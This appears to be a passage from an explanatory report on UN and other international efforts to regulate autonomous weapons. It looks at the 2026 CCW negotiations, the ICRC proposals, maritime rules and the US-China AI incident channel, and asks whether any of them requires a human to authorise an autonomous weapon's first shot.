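The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, its group of governmental experts adopted a set of agreed elements after three years of work. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries backed the text.

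The treaty's review conference then had to decide what to do with these elements. It ended early on 21 November, after a night of negotiation, with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, so the conference left that question open. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The treaty works by consensus, so any of the three could have blocked a stronger mandate. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's objections about procedure had already forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings that week.

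Governments also disagree about what they have accepted. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript of a September preparatory meeting, Russia says that states should choose their own methods of human control and that it sees no need for new restrictions. Austria complains that a few delegations forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

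The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December, has no clause about who may fire first. It requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and calls for states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. A human approval would need nearly the same limits under a no-first-fire rule. A state could satisfy such a rule by setting the number of engagements to zero until somebody had fired at the weapon, but the draft does not require this.

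The omission follows from the subject of the talks, international humanitarian law. That law governs conduct in an armed conflict, and there may be no armed conflict before the first shot at the reef. A rule about starting a fight between two warships therefore doesn't fit naturally into such a text the way a ban on attacking civilians does.

In the United Nations transcript of the September meeting, the chair explained that an autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do, whatever its designers intended it for. That would make it harder for a state to exempt a coastal gun by calling it defensive. Türkiye then said it understood one paragraph to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits a human had authorised beforehand. If those limits allowed the gun to fire at an approaching ship, Türkiye's reading would permit a first shot that no human had specifically approved.

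The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) repeats its call for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. The draft already contains a version of the first ban but not the second. The ICRC would also restrict all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships, which are unlikely to turn out to be civilian. The frigate at the reef would qualify as a target. After the November conference, A News reports, the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had asked for negotiations.

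Rules for autonomous ships are moving slowly too. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, planned a voluntary code for 2025 and a mandatory one for 2028, according to CNAS. By 2025 it had postponed them to 2026 and 2032. The code is for cargo ships, so it would affect the patrol boat only if navies chose to copy it.

The newest arrangement is between the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. It is unclear whether the channel covers weapons. If it does, a government could use it to explain that a machine had fired by mistake, provided the other side answered. In February 2023, after the United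 States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

None of these agreements or drafts is known to require a human to authorise an autonomous weapon's first shot. INCSEA forbids ships to launch anything towards passing ships, but it does not cover uncrewed ships. The India-China accord of 1996 covers machines, and near the disputed line it is stricter than a no-first-fire rule because it forbids either side to open fire even on a human order. However, it applies only to a strip of mountain border a few kilometres wide, and its negotiators had soldiers with rifles in mind.
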